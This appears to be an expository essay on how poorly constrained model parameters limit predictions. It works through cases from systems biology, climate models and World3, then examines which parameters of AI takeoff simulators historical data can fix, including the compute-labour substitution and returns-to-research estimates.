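To measure the damage, White and colleagues added a term for model error to each reading and assumed that it was f times the size of the measurement error. They estimated f from the misfit:

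f = √(score / (M − N) − 1)

Here M is the number of readings and N the number of parameters. For the designed experiments f was 3.7, so the total error was √(1 + 3.7²), or about 3.8 times the measurement error. The uncertainty of the parameters therefore rose from 10% to almost 40%, which is still far better than the original uncertainty of up to a factor of a million. But the error on each predicted protein activity also rose from 10% to almost 40%. This left the predictions with little use, because a band of one standard deviation either side covered nearly the whole range of possible values.

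The 40% figure probably makes the parameters look more accurate than they are, and some of the predictions less accurate. The formula assumes that model error is independent from one reading to the next, but the fitted curves were consistently too high or too low across whole time series, which can shift parameters far from their true values. The formula also applies one f to all the data, including data on any proteins the model still described well. White and colleagues suggest that using a separate f for each time series might make some predictions usable.

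A stand-in model is also weaker evidence than an experiment, so White and colleagues used real measurements in their second case. They studied how mouse intestinal cells survive two doses of radiation, and whether giving the larger dose first changes survival. A six-parameter model of DNA repair fitted the first 19 experiments and reproduced the effect of dose order, but its parameters were very uncertain. They searched 21,870 possible conditions for the most informative ones, and new experiments brought the total to 35. The estimate of one parameter, f, rose from 0.76, with a standard error of 0.41, to 2.0, with a standard error of 0.33. However, the refitted model could no longer predict the effect of dose order.

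These results do not mean that uncertain parameters are good in themselves. The DNA repair model was just as wrong before the new experiments, but its parameters could be adjusted to compensate for the error under the original conditions. The extra experiments constrained the parameters too tightly for that. They also showed that repair probably involves several processes running at different speeds, which is useful for improving the model.

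White and colleagues think that the difficulty may be general. If nature itself has effects of every size, with no gap between important and negligible ones, any manageable model will leave out something only slightly weaker than what it includes. In the best case, they estimate, the omitted combinations continue the model's own sequence of eigenvalues, each r times the one before. Omitting them then adds λ₀r/(1 − r) to the score, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue in the model. This stays below the contribution from noise only if

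λ₀ < (M − N)(1 − r)/r

With 68 readings, 48 parameters and r = 3/4, λ₀ has to be below about 7, so the weakest combination of parameters in the model has an uncertainty of at least 39%. Any experiment of that size that determined it more precisely would also expose what the model leaves out. This rough argument depends on nature lacking the gaps that make some theories in physics so accurate. The two cases fit the argument but are too few to establish it for complex systems in general.

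Experimenters can avoid some of this trouble by choosing measurements that respond to the same few parameter combinations as the prediction they care about. Transtrum notes that this takes fewer new experiments and often leaves the individual parameters as uncertain as before. Apgar and colleagues had considered this option but doubted that it would save much work, since five experiments could determine every parameter. That reasoning is much less persuasive if the five experiments involve conditions that the model cannot describe.

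## When can predictions be trusted although the parameters are unknown?

A forecaster often doesn't need exact parameter values. The PC12 ensemble gave a narrow prediction of ERK activity even though the fit left all 48 rates very uncertain. But in the storm example, two parameter sets that fitted almost equally well gave 1.3 and 3.0 millimetres for day 10. The two cases differ in how much the prediction changes when the parameters move along sloppy directions, which a short formula measures.

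### The variance of a prediction

Let z be the quantity we want to predict, and let s be the change in z per unit of distance for small steps along one eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix. A step of length a raises the misfit by ½λa², where λ is the eigenvalue, so when λ is small, even a fairly long step barely worsens the fit. If the measurement errors are normal and we had no prior reason to prefer one position along the eigenvector to another, the position has variance 1/λ after the fit. This direction therefore adds s²/λ to the variance of z.

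The cost contains no terms that link one eigenvector to another, so the positions along different eigenvectors vary independently and their contributions add up:

variance of z ≈ Σ sᵢ² / λᵢ

Gutenkunst and colleagues used the same calculation to find the uncertainty of a single parameter, which is equivalent to choosing the logarithm of that parameter as z.

A sloppy direction does no harm if the prediction barely depends on it, but that dependence may have to be very weak. If a direction's eigenvalue is a millionth of the largest, and the prediction is a thousandth as sensitive to that direction as to the stiffest one, both directions add the same variance to the prediction.

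Quantities like those in the data meet this requirement almost automatically. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the readings' squared sensitivities to the corresponding direction, in units of the measurement error, so a direction can be sloppy only if every reading hardly responds to it. If we apply the formula to each of the M fitted readings and add the results, the total is at most N times the variance of the measurement error, where N is the number of unknowns. The average is therefore at most N/M times that variance, however widely the eigenvalues are spread. The PC12 fit had 59 unknowns and 68 readings, so its fitted curves were typically uncertain by no more than √(59/68), or about 93%, of the measurement error.

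### Predicting the total and predicting a part

The detector in the two-decay example records only the total radiation from two substances, which decay at rates of 1 and 1.2. If its error is 0.001 when it averages over one unit of time, the formula gives these standard errors for five predictions about time 1.

| Prediction for time 1 | Value | Standard error | Share of variance from the sloppy direction |
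|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal | 0.669 | 0.00085 | 18% |
| Total if both rates doubled | 0.226 | 0.00065 | 38% |
| Total if only the faster rate doubled | 0.459 | 0.00175 | 87% |
| Slower substance alone | 0.368 | 0.00469 | 99% |
| Faster substance alone | 0.301 | 0.00505 | 99% |

The standard error for either substance alone is about six times that for the total. Raising the slower rate and lowering the faster one leaves the total almost unchanged, so we cannot rule out such a shift from the detector's readings. Someone who removes one substance and measures what is left sees the full effect of the shift.

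It is therefore easy to predict how an unchanged system will behave, but usually hard to predict the effect of removing or changing one of its parts. The second row is an exception because doubling both rates only makes the same signal run twice as fast, so the total at time 1 equals the original total at time 2, which the detector has already recorded. The effect of an intervention is easier to predict when the intervention resembles variation already in the data, or when the part it removes has little influence, as with the PI3K branch of the PC12 model.

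*Automated model calibration with parallel MCMC* describes fitting a model of the heart and blood vessels to a patient's data. The data left one property of the left ventricle poorly determined, probably because a measurement of that ventricle was missing. The model still predicted the patient's blood pressure with little uncertainty, although the uncertainty was somewhat greater while the heart was contracting.

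Predicting unmeasured quantities is riskier. *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* found that a little noise in the measured variables could make predictions of the unmeasured ones unreliable.

Even a perfect fit does not reveal this. In *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models*, researchers generated artificial data from a 12-parameter model of an electric current in heart cells, then fitted the model to those data from many starting points. The 45 best fits all looked perfect, although their parameters differed substantially. The review concludes that these differences become a problem when a new prediction depends strongly on parameter values that the data did not determine.

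### What has to stay the same

The variance formula assumes that the equations are right and that the sensitivities at the best fit still apply when the predicted event happens. Both assumptions are most plausible if the system stays in the same regime, the same mechanisms dominate, the model's structural error is small, and the predicted quantity is close to those in the data.

A change of regime can make the formula useless, because sensitivities measured on one side of a boundary may not apply on the other. In Mark-0, one such boundary separates full employment from persistent unemployment. A change in the dominant mechanism has a similar effect, which is why a generator model fitted to a late record cannot predict the next swing.

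Model discrepancy adds an error that the formula leaves out, and more readings of the same kind do not shrink it. This error can also matter more as the parameters become better known, as happened when White and colleagues fitted the PC12 model to data from the optimal experiments.

The last condition is harder to apply. Taken literally, Transtrum and colleagues' comparison with interpolation would rule out forecasting, because every forecast lies beyond the data in time. A more useful test is whether the future will depend on combinations of parameters that have had little effect so far, as the later part of a logistic curve depends on its ceiling.

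### Searching for the highest and lowest prediction

The formula describes only small changes around one fit. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn against trusting any prediction that comes from the best-fit parameter set alone, and an ensemble of parameter sets can also mislead if it misses the extremes. A modeller can instead search directly among the parameter sets that fit acceptably for the ones that give the highest and lowest predictions.

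The storm example is simple enough to do this completely. The earlier GLUE calculation accepted runs with a mean squared error of up to 1, and the three that qualified predicted between 0.8 and 3.0 millimetres for day 10. Searching all values of c and k that meet the same standard gives a wider range.

| Prediction | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow on day 4 | 3.9 mm | 7.4 mm | 1.9 |
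| Flow on day 10 | 0.5 mm | 3.9 mm | 7.5 |

The forecast for day 10 is highest when all the rain enters the store and a tenth of the water drains each day. No other choice of c and k gives a higher value, whether or not it fits the three readings, so the upper limit comes entirely from the equation. If the river actually delivered 5 millimetres on day 10, no parameters in this acceptable set would have predicted it.

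Larger models need an optimisation program, such as the one the systems biologist Gunnar Cedersund described in 2012. It minimises the model's misfit to the data minus w times the prediction, where the weight w starts near zero. Increasing w raises the prediction but worsens the fit, and the program stops when the fit reaches the limit of acceptability. Running it again with the sign of the prediction term reversed gives the lowest prediction. A prediction that stays within narrow limits across all acceptable parameter sets is a core prediction. On a complicated model of insulin signalling, Cedersund's procedure improved on the limits found by collecting acceptable parameter sets.

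A related method, the prediction profile likelihood, applies profile likelihood to a prediction instead of a parameter. The modeller fixes the prediction at each of many values, refits all the parameters under that constraint, and keeps the values that still allow a good enough fit. This takes many fits, while Cedersund's procedure in principle takes one difficult optimisation for each end of the range. But each fit starts close to the previous one, so the search is less likely to jump between very different kinds of behaviour.

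Another shortcut is to run the model only from points on the edge of the acceptable set, where the extreme predictions usually lie. *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* does this for a growth model with four parameters. It takes the parameters two at a time, refits the other two, and finds 500 points on the edge of the 95% region for each pair. Running the model from these points gave a prediction interval close to the one from the full likelihood. The storm example is an exception, because the parameter set that gives the highest flow on day 10 has a mean squared error of 0.74, well inside the limit of 1.

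A core prediction is also a good test of a model. If a measurement falls clearly outside the prediction's narrow range, no acceptable parameter set can explain it, and the modeller has to reject the equations or question the data. The modeller should confirm this by refitting the model to the old and new data together, because the new measurement also has an error. A prediction with a wide range is a poor test, but measuring that quantity will probably reveal more about the parameters. All of these methods can report too narrow a range if the optimiser gets stuck.

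### Climate models and twentieth-century warming

Greenhouse gases warm the planet. Aerosols, fine particles largely from burning fuel, cool it overall by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Climate scientists express both effects as a forcing, a change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

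Climate models reproduced the warming of the twentieth century with different combinations of forcing and climate sensitivity. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found that the total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, and that models with a higher sensitivity tended to have a lower forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold. Each modelling group had published its own simulation of the past, and together these simulations formed something like an unplanned ensemble.

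A toy calculation shows what this means for forecasts. It ignores the time the oceans take to warm, and treats warming as a response factor times the net forcing, which is the greenhouse forcing minus the aerosol cooling. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to give the twofold and threefold differences that Kiehl reported.

| | Low sensitivity, weak aerosols | High sensitivity, strong aerosols |
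|---|---|---|
| Warming per watt per square metre | 0.33 °C | 0.67 °C |
| Greenhouse forcing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Aerosol cooling | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Warming so far | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Warming if both forcings double | 1.6 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Warming if the aerosols disappear | 1.0 °C | 2.0 °C |

The two models agree as long as greenhouse gases and aerosols grow in proportion. They disagree when one of these pollutants is removed, as in the two-decay example. The real future is closer to the last row, because clean-air laws reduce aerosols, which fall out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries.

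Scientists did not need to know the sensitivity to find out whether greenhouse gases had contributed to the warming. They took the pattern of temperature change that each cause should produce across the globe and over time, and scaled each pattern up or down to match the observations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explained in its fourth assessment report (IPCC (2007)) that errors in the size of a forcing, or of a model's response to it, should not affect the result, provided that the large-scale pattern is right. The scaling compensates for errors in the quantity that the temperature record determines poorly. Such errors can still affect forecasts of how much warming will follow when the mix of forcings changes.

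More of the same data did not quickly resolve the uncertainty. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, examined the same trade-off and concluded that the model average probably underestimated the strength of climate feedbacks over the whole century. The panel put the likely range of sensitivity at 2 to 4.5 °C in 2007 and widened it to 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C only in 2021, after combining the temperature record with studies of clouds and evidence from ancient climates. The added evidence helped because it depends on sensitivity but not in the same way on twentieth-century aerosols.

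### World3 and the limits to growth

World3 is the simulator used for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that the Club of Rome commissioned. It treats the world as a single region and links its population, industry, farming, resources and pollution. Its makers ran it under different assumptions to explore possible futures and did not intend the results as exact predictions.

In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version with data on ten variables, including population, food and industrial output.

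| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast innovation | Moderate decline as technology becomes costly |
| Stabilized world | The same innovation, and new social priorities from 2002 | Population levels off and welfare stays high |

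All four followed the data fairly closely. The second and third fitted best, but Herrington could not tell them apart because they diverge significantly only after 2020. One ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. The stabilized world fitted worst, though often not by much.

In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington described the close fit of all four scenarios as a testament to World3's accuracy. The fit is some evidence that the model describes the growth phase well, but hardly any evidence about what comes afterwards, because four scenarios with very different endings passed the same test. The tolerances were also wide, at 20% for a variable's value and 50% for its rate of change. Herrington draws a conclusion from what the two best-fitting scenarios share, a halt in the growth of welfare, food and industrial output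 within a decade or so. But two scenarios are a very small sample of the parameter sets that might fit.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted 35 parameters to find the best match to about 50 years of data. The best set had an error 18% below that of the business-as-usual scenario. However, it lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116 and raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75% to an impossible 102%. The error for human welfare also doubled. These results suggest that the parameters were compensating for faults in the equations or the data.

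The recalibrated model collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run out, but the data did not determine the initial stock of resources. Nebel and colleagues' search ended slightly below the usual value when it started there, and between the usual value and double that value when it started from double, with a slightly lower total error. They also found that business as usual fitted better than the version with doubled resources, the opposite of Herrington's ranking, and they acknowledge that the cause of the collapse is ambiguous. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, had already noted that available data cannot easily test some of the model's key assumptions.

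Nebel and colleagues consider their calibration valid only while the curves are still rising, because a collapse would probably change how the parts of society affect each other. They also say the timing of the peak is unreliable. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares their curve, which implied a significant slump by 2025, with later motor vehicle production figures, and the two do not match. One industry is only a rough check on the world economy, but we would expect this mismatch if the date of the peak depended on parameters that the rising curves hardly constrain.

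*Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) fitted 54 of the model's constants to 22 data series. A search from the standard values reached an error of 0.826, and the best of 15 searches from scattered starting points reached 0.803. The searches confirmed that the model has several separate local best fits.

They also found faults that no choice of constants could fix. The model has no productivity growth of its own, so it could not reproduce the acceleration of output after 2000. Its stock of resources can only shrink, whereas proved reserves grew over the period because discoveries outpaced extraction. They therefore left resources out of the fit and set the initial stock from the latest figure for reserves. This initial stock, which determines when the business-as-usual scenario collapses, was assumed rather than fitted.

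In every recalibration that Nebel and colleagues tried, growth still overshot and collapsed, and they consider that pattern robust. It may well be robust to the parameters they varied, but every run used the same equations. Those equations assume a finite stock of resources and, as the economist Robert Solow objected in 1973, leave out the rising prices that would make firms switch to substitutes. Agreement among the runs cannot test these assumptions, because every run shares them. Likewise, finding that a claim about AI takeoff holds at every setting of a simulator does not test the assumptions built into the simulator's equations.

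## Which parameters of AI takeoff simulators does history fix?

Most simulators of AI takeoff contain the same feedback loop. Researchers and computers produce research, which raises software efficiency. Software efficiency doubles when an AI can reach the same performance with half as much computation (or compute). Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by the compute used to train an AI. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of research tasks. This AI labour adds to human labour and speeds up research.

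Until about 2025, humans did almost all of this work, so the record mostly covers the part of the loop in which human labour and compute raise software efficiency. All three have grown fairly steadily, which makes that part easy to fit. But steady growth is poor evidence of what happens once AI supplies the labour.

### Three versions of the loop

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can run it with other parameter values. The model divides work into many tasks, and effective compute determines how many of them AI can do. As AI improves, it takes over tasks in software and hardware research, and investors spend more on both, so progress in these fields speeds up.

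*GATE* models the feedback loop through the whole economy. Automation raises world output, and a simulated planner divides that output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital. The pace of software research depends on spending, so AI speeds it up by making the world richer.

The AI Futures Model simulates a single AI company and leaves out the wider economy. It has 33 parameters by METR's count, partly because it treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments the company can run. Research taste is the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and it determines how much each experiment contributes. Coding matters most until the Automated Coder, the milestone at which the company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. After that, the fastest takeoffs come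 mainly from improvements in taste.

All three simulators take their starting conditions, such as company spending and the growth rates of compute and software efficiency, largely from data. The parameters for later stages of the loop rest much more on judgement. Davidson's central guess is that an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and that one able to do 20% of them would take one ten-thousandth as many. The first figure comes from comparisons with the human brain. The second is a compromise between opposing arguments. Humans have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and a neural network three times as large needs about ten times as much training compute, which suggests a small gap between the two training requirements. But AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it may automate the first 20% long before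 the rest.

GATE's documentation, by Epoch AI, gives the reasoning behind every default value. The table shows some of those that govern AI progress.

| Parameter | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of hardware efficiency | 27.5% a year | Measured trend |
| Growth of software efficiency | 70% a year | Measured trends, adjusted downwards |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Published estimates, mostly between 0.5 and 5 |
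| Returns to scale in software research | 0.14 | Data on a chess program, adjusted for rising prices |
| Training compute for full automation | 10³⁶·⁵ operations | Comparisons with brains and evolution |
| Highest possible software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level | Rough arguments for anything from 100 to 10¹² |

Even the measured values involve some judgement. Studies of language and image models found that software efficiency doubles every 8 to 16 months, and Epoch AI chose the slow end of that range because progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on a benchmark. In Epoch AI's experience, GATE's results depend most on the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software research. There is no historical record for the first two.

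GATE contains a constant that makes simulated growth in software efficiency match observed growth at the start of the run. This match is a weak check on the model, because the constant adjusts to give the same 70% a year in 2025 whatever returns the user chooses.

The AI Futures Model relies more on recent AI data than the other two. It estimates effective compute from the trend in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The model also matches an estimate of today's coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. But someone still has to decide how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs and how quickly AI will acquire research taste. The evidence on how much taste varies among human researchers includes a survey with 12 responses. The model's makers acknowledge that only some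 of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

### Two settings with the same history

All three simulators describe software research with some version of a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed for research in general. In the form used here, which is also close to the one in METR's eight-parameter model, it is

S′/S = k · L^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, S′/S is its growth rate, L is labour and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research gains from more labour and more compute, respectively. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better, and the constant k sets the overall speed.

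Suppose labour, compute and software efficiency have all grown at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. This is only possible if the growth of labour and compute exactly offsets the growing difficulty:

β · g_S = α · g_L + ζ · g_C

Each g is a growth rate, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the quantity grows in a year. The record gives one equation for three unknown exponents. A longer or more precise record of the same steady growth would still give only one equation, so the exponents are structurally non-identifiable.

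Two settings of the exponents, with illustrative values throughout, show how much this matters. Suppose labour doubles each year while compute grows 2.6-fold and software efficiency fivefold, so their annual log growth rates are 0.693, 0.956 and 1.609.

| Setting | α (labour) | ζ (compute) | β (difficulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.42 |

Compute drives most of the progress in setting A, and labour does in setting B. Both satisfy the equation, apart from rounding in β. They give identical histories, and identical futures for as long as the three trends last, so no measure of fit could distinguish them.

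Now let AI do all the labour. A given stock of compute can run twice as many AI workers when software becomes twice as efficient, so labour is proportional to CS. Suppose also that compute stops growing, and that the AI workers start out contributing exactly as much as the humans they replace, so the growth rate doesn't jump. If we measure software efficiency from 1 at the moment of the handover, the law becomes

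S′/S = 1.609 · S^(α − β)

Growth now speeds up if α is larger than β, as in setting B. In setting A, α is smaller, so each improvement adds fewer useful workers than the next one requires, and growth slows.

| Years after the handover | Old trend | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 6.1 | 56 |
| 2 | 25 | 9.5 | 3,800 |
| 2.2 | 34 | 11 | 18 million |

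Setting B reaches infinity shortly after the last row, at 2.22 years. Real software can't do that, so simulators usually include a ceiling. With GATE's default ceiling of 10,000, which gradually slows growth as software approaches it, setting B reaches about 145 after 2.2 years and setting A reaches about 9. The two settings fit the past equally well, but their results still differ 16-fold.

With these growth rates, whether growth accelerates after the handover depends on whether labour's share of the two research exponents, α/(α + ζ), is above 51%. The share is 22% in setting A and 78% in setting B. The range of 12% to 35% in METR's eight-parameter model would include A and exclude B, but it is only an educated guess.

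A less steady history could distinguish the two settings, but there has been no period like a year in which compute stayed flat while labour kept doubling. By the end of such a year, software growth would have slowed from fivefold a year to 2.7-fold in setting A, but only to fourfold in setting B.

### Can labour replace compute?

Company accounts give another estimate of labour's share. A company that minimises its costs keeps hiring until a dollar spent on researchers adds as much to research as a dollar spent on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. A labour share of one third would put α/β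 at about 0.6 in the example above, so growth would slow after the handover.

This would settle the question if labour's share stayed the same when AI made labour abundant. Whether it would depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The law above has constant exponents, so it assumes that σ is exactly 1 and the share stays the same. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labour can largely make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and scarce compute eventually holds research back however many AI workers there are.

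Small differences below 1 have large effects. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with σ at about 0.83. With compute fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could then speed up software progress about 30-fold. The result follows from the standard formula for research effort:

effort = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

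At a σ of 0.83, ρ is −0.2. As labour grows without bound, its term shrinks to zero, and effort levels off at 2⁵, or 32, times the starting level. With the same equal weights, the limit would be 4 times the starting level if ρ were −0.5, and about 100 times at the AI Futures Model's central value of about −0.15.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. It used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The paper estimated σ from how strongly the ratio of compute to staff responded to the relative price.

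The first specification treats all research compute alike and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so it measures a company's useful input as its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that an experiment of this size has become more expensive relative to wages, even though compute has become cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

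The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts. If compute and labour are substitutes, AI labour can produce an explosion with fixed compute as long as the returns to research effort outweigh the rising difficulty of improvements. If they are complements, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion requires a negative β, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

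The data can't show which specification is right. The second accounts for 98% of the variation and the first for 86%, but the second would fit closely even if the theory were wrong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As a result, training compute appears on both sides of the equation in the second specification.

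The assumed ratio of experiment compute to training compute, one to three, is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. That would make the ratio nine to one, though the definitions may not match exactly. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

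The first estimate is also less robust than it looks. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of 1. They both also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes their findings on substitution as inconclusive.

### What are the returns to research?

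Many studies avoid the question of compute by treating research as having a single input. If that input is labour, ζ is zero and the steady-growth equation gives α/β = g_S/g_L, which is 2.3 for the growth rates in the example. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI takes over the labour, software progress accelerates when the return is above 1.

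Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates of this kind.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but they would fall considerably if compute were counted as an input. In Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), compute makes up about two thirds of research effort. Labour and compute together grew at a rate of about 1.15 and software efficiency at about 1.1, so the return to the two inputs combined is close to 1. If compute stops growing, AI labour can supply only the remaining third of the effort, so the effective return falls about threefold,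 to well below 1.

Tadepalli's own estimate is based on a different objection to the single-input approach. The standard model adds up researchers as if they were interchangeable, so enough beginners could always replace an outstanding scientist. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, all of which are necessary, and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can already do.

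An explosion on fixed compute needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has a return that must be above 1, and in the long run the smaller return determines whether progress speeds up. Tadepalli can estimate both returns from ratios of growth rates, with labour as the only research input, because the unit used to measure the level of AI technology cancels out. The model's individual exponents can't be estimated from history because they depend on that unit, and there is no natural choice for it.

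The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli puts the first at 0.92 and the second is 0.86, so the return is 1.07, barely enough for an explosion. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that measure quite different things.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Growth rate | Weight | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
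| Falling cost of running AI models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training of image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains that don't depend on the scale of training | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Estimating the capability return takes more steps, because nobody has a list of which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. If we know how research work is distributed across task lengths, we can then calculate from the growth of time horizons how fast the human share shrinks. Tadepalli estimates this distribution from tasks that METR has timed people doing, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute, and gets a capability return of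 3.45.

That figure is well above 1, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 15 of the timed tasks took longer than the four-hour threshold used for the estimate, and with a one-hour threshold the return falls to about 1.4. The calculation also needs an elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which no one has estimated. Tadepalli uses GATE's value of 0.61, which came from studies of capital and labour in the whole economy.

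To allow for these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. The 95% range was 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion, and it would change with a different weighting of the four sources.

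Of the six inputs, the growth rate of efficiency matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency was also the smaller of the two returns in 80% of draws.

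These percentages are only as reliable as the model, which leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges this but allows for it only by letting research inputs grow at up to 1.15 instead of 0.86. Growth of 1.15 would give an efficiency return of 0.80. This adjustment accounts for faster growth of inputs in the past, but not for the possibility that a fixed supply of experiments will hold back AI researchers in future.

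### Measuring the feedback directly

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid specifying how labour and compute combine. They ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, which an AI company could in principle measure without knowing α, ζ or σ. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better software > 1

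They take the return to research to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points when software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

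Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be strengthening.

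The comparison depends heavily on how fast software efficiency grows. The calculation uses threefold yearly growth, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a published estimate of tenfold. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But they consider the fourfold estimate of productivity very likely too high. It also measures how much faster people work, and research as a whole speeds up by less because labour is only one of its inputs. The calculation therefore can't show that acceleration has begun, but switching from one published growth rate to the other is enough to reverse its result.

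The steady growth behind these calculations may also be ending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out of their calculation because nobody outside the company knows what share of research spending that compute represents. Sudden changes like this make the steady-growth formula less reliable, but they could eventually allow researchers to estimate the exponents separately, if companies published the figures. A company could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive, and suggest using AI workers instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the compute.

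### Software gains that need more compute

All of these estimates assume that better software is equally useful at any scale of training. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues compares two rules for how AI capability depends on software efficiency, A, and training compute, T:

capability = A · T

capability = min(A, T) · T

In the second rule, which is deliberately extreme, a software improvement helps only if there is enough compute to use it. The two rules give identical results as long as software, A, stays below compute, T, so we can't tell which is right from a history in which both grow together. If compute stops growing, capability keeps rising with software under the first rule but stops at T² under the second.

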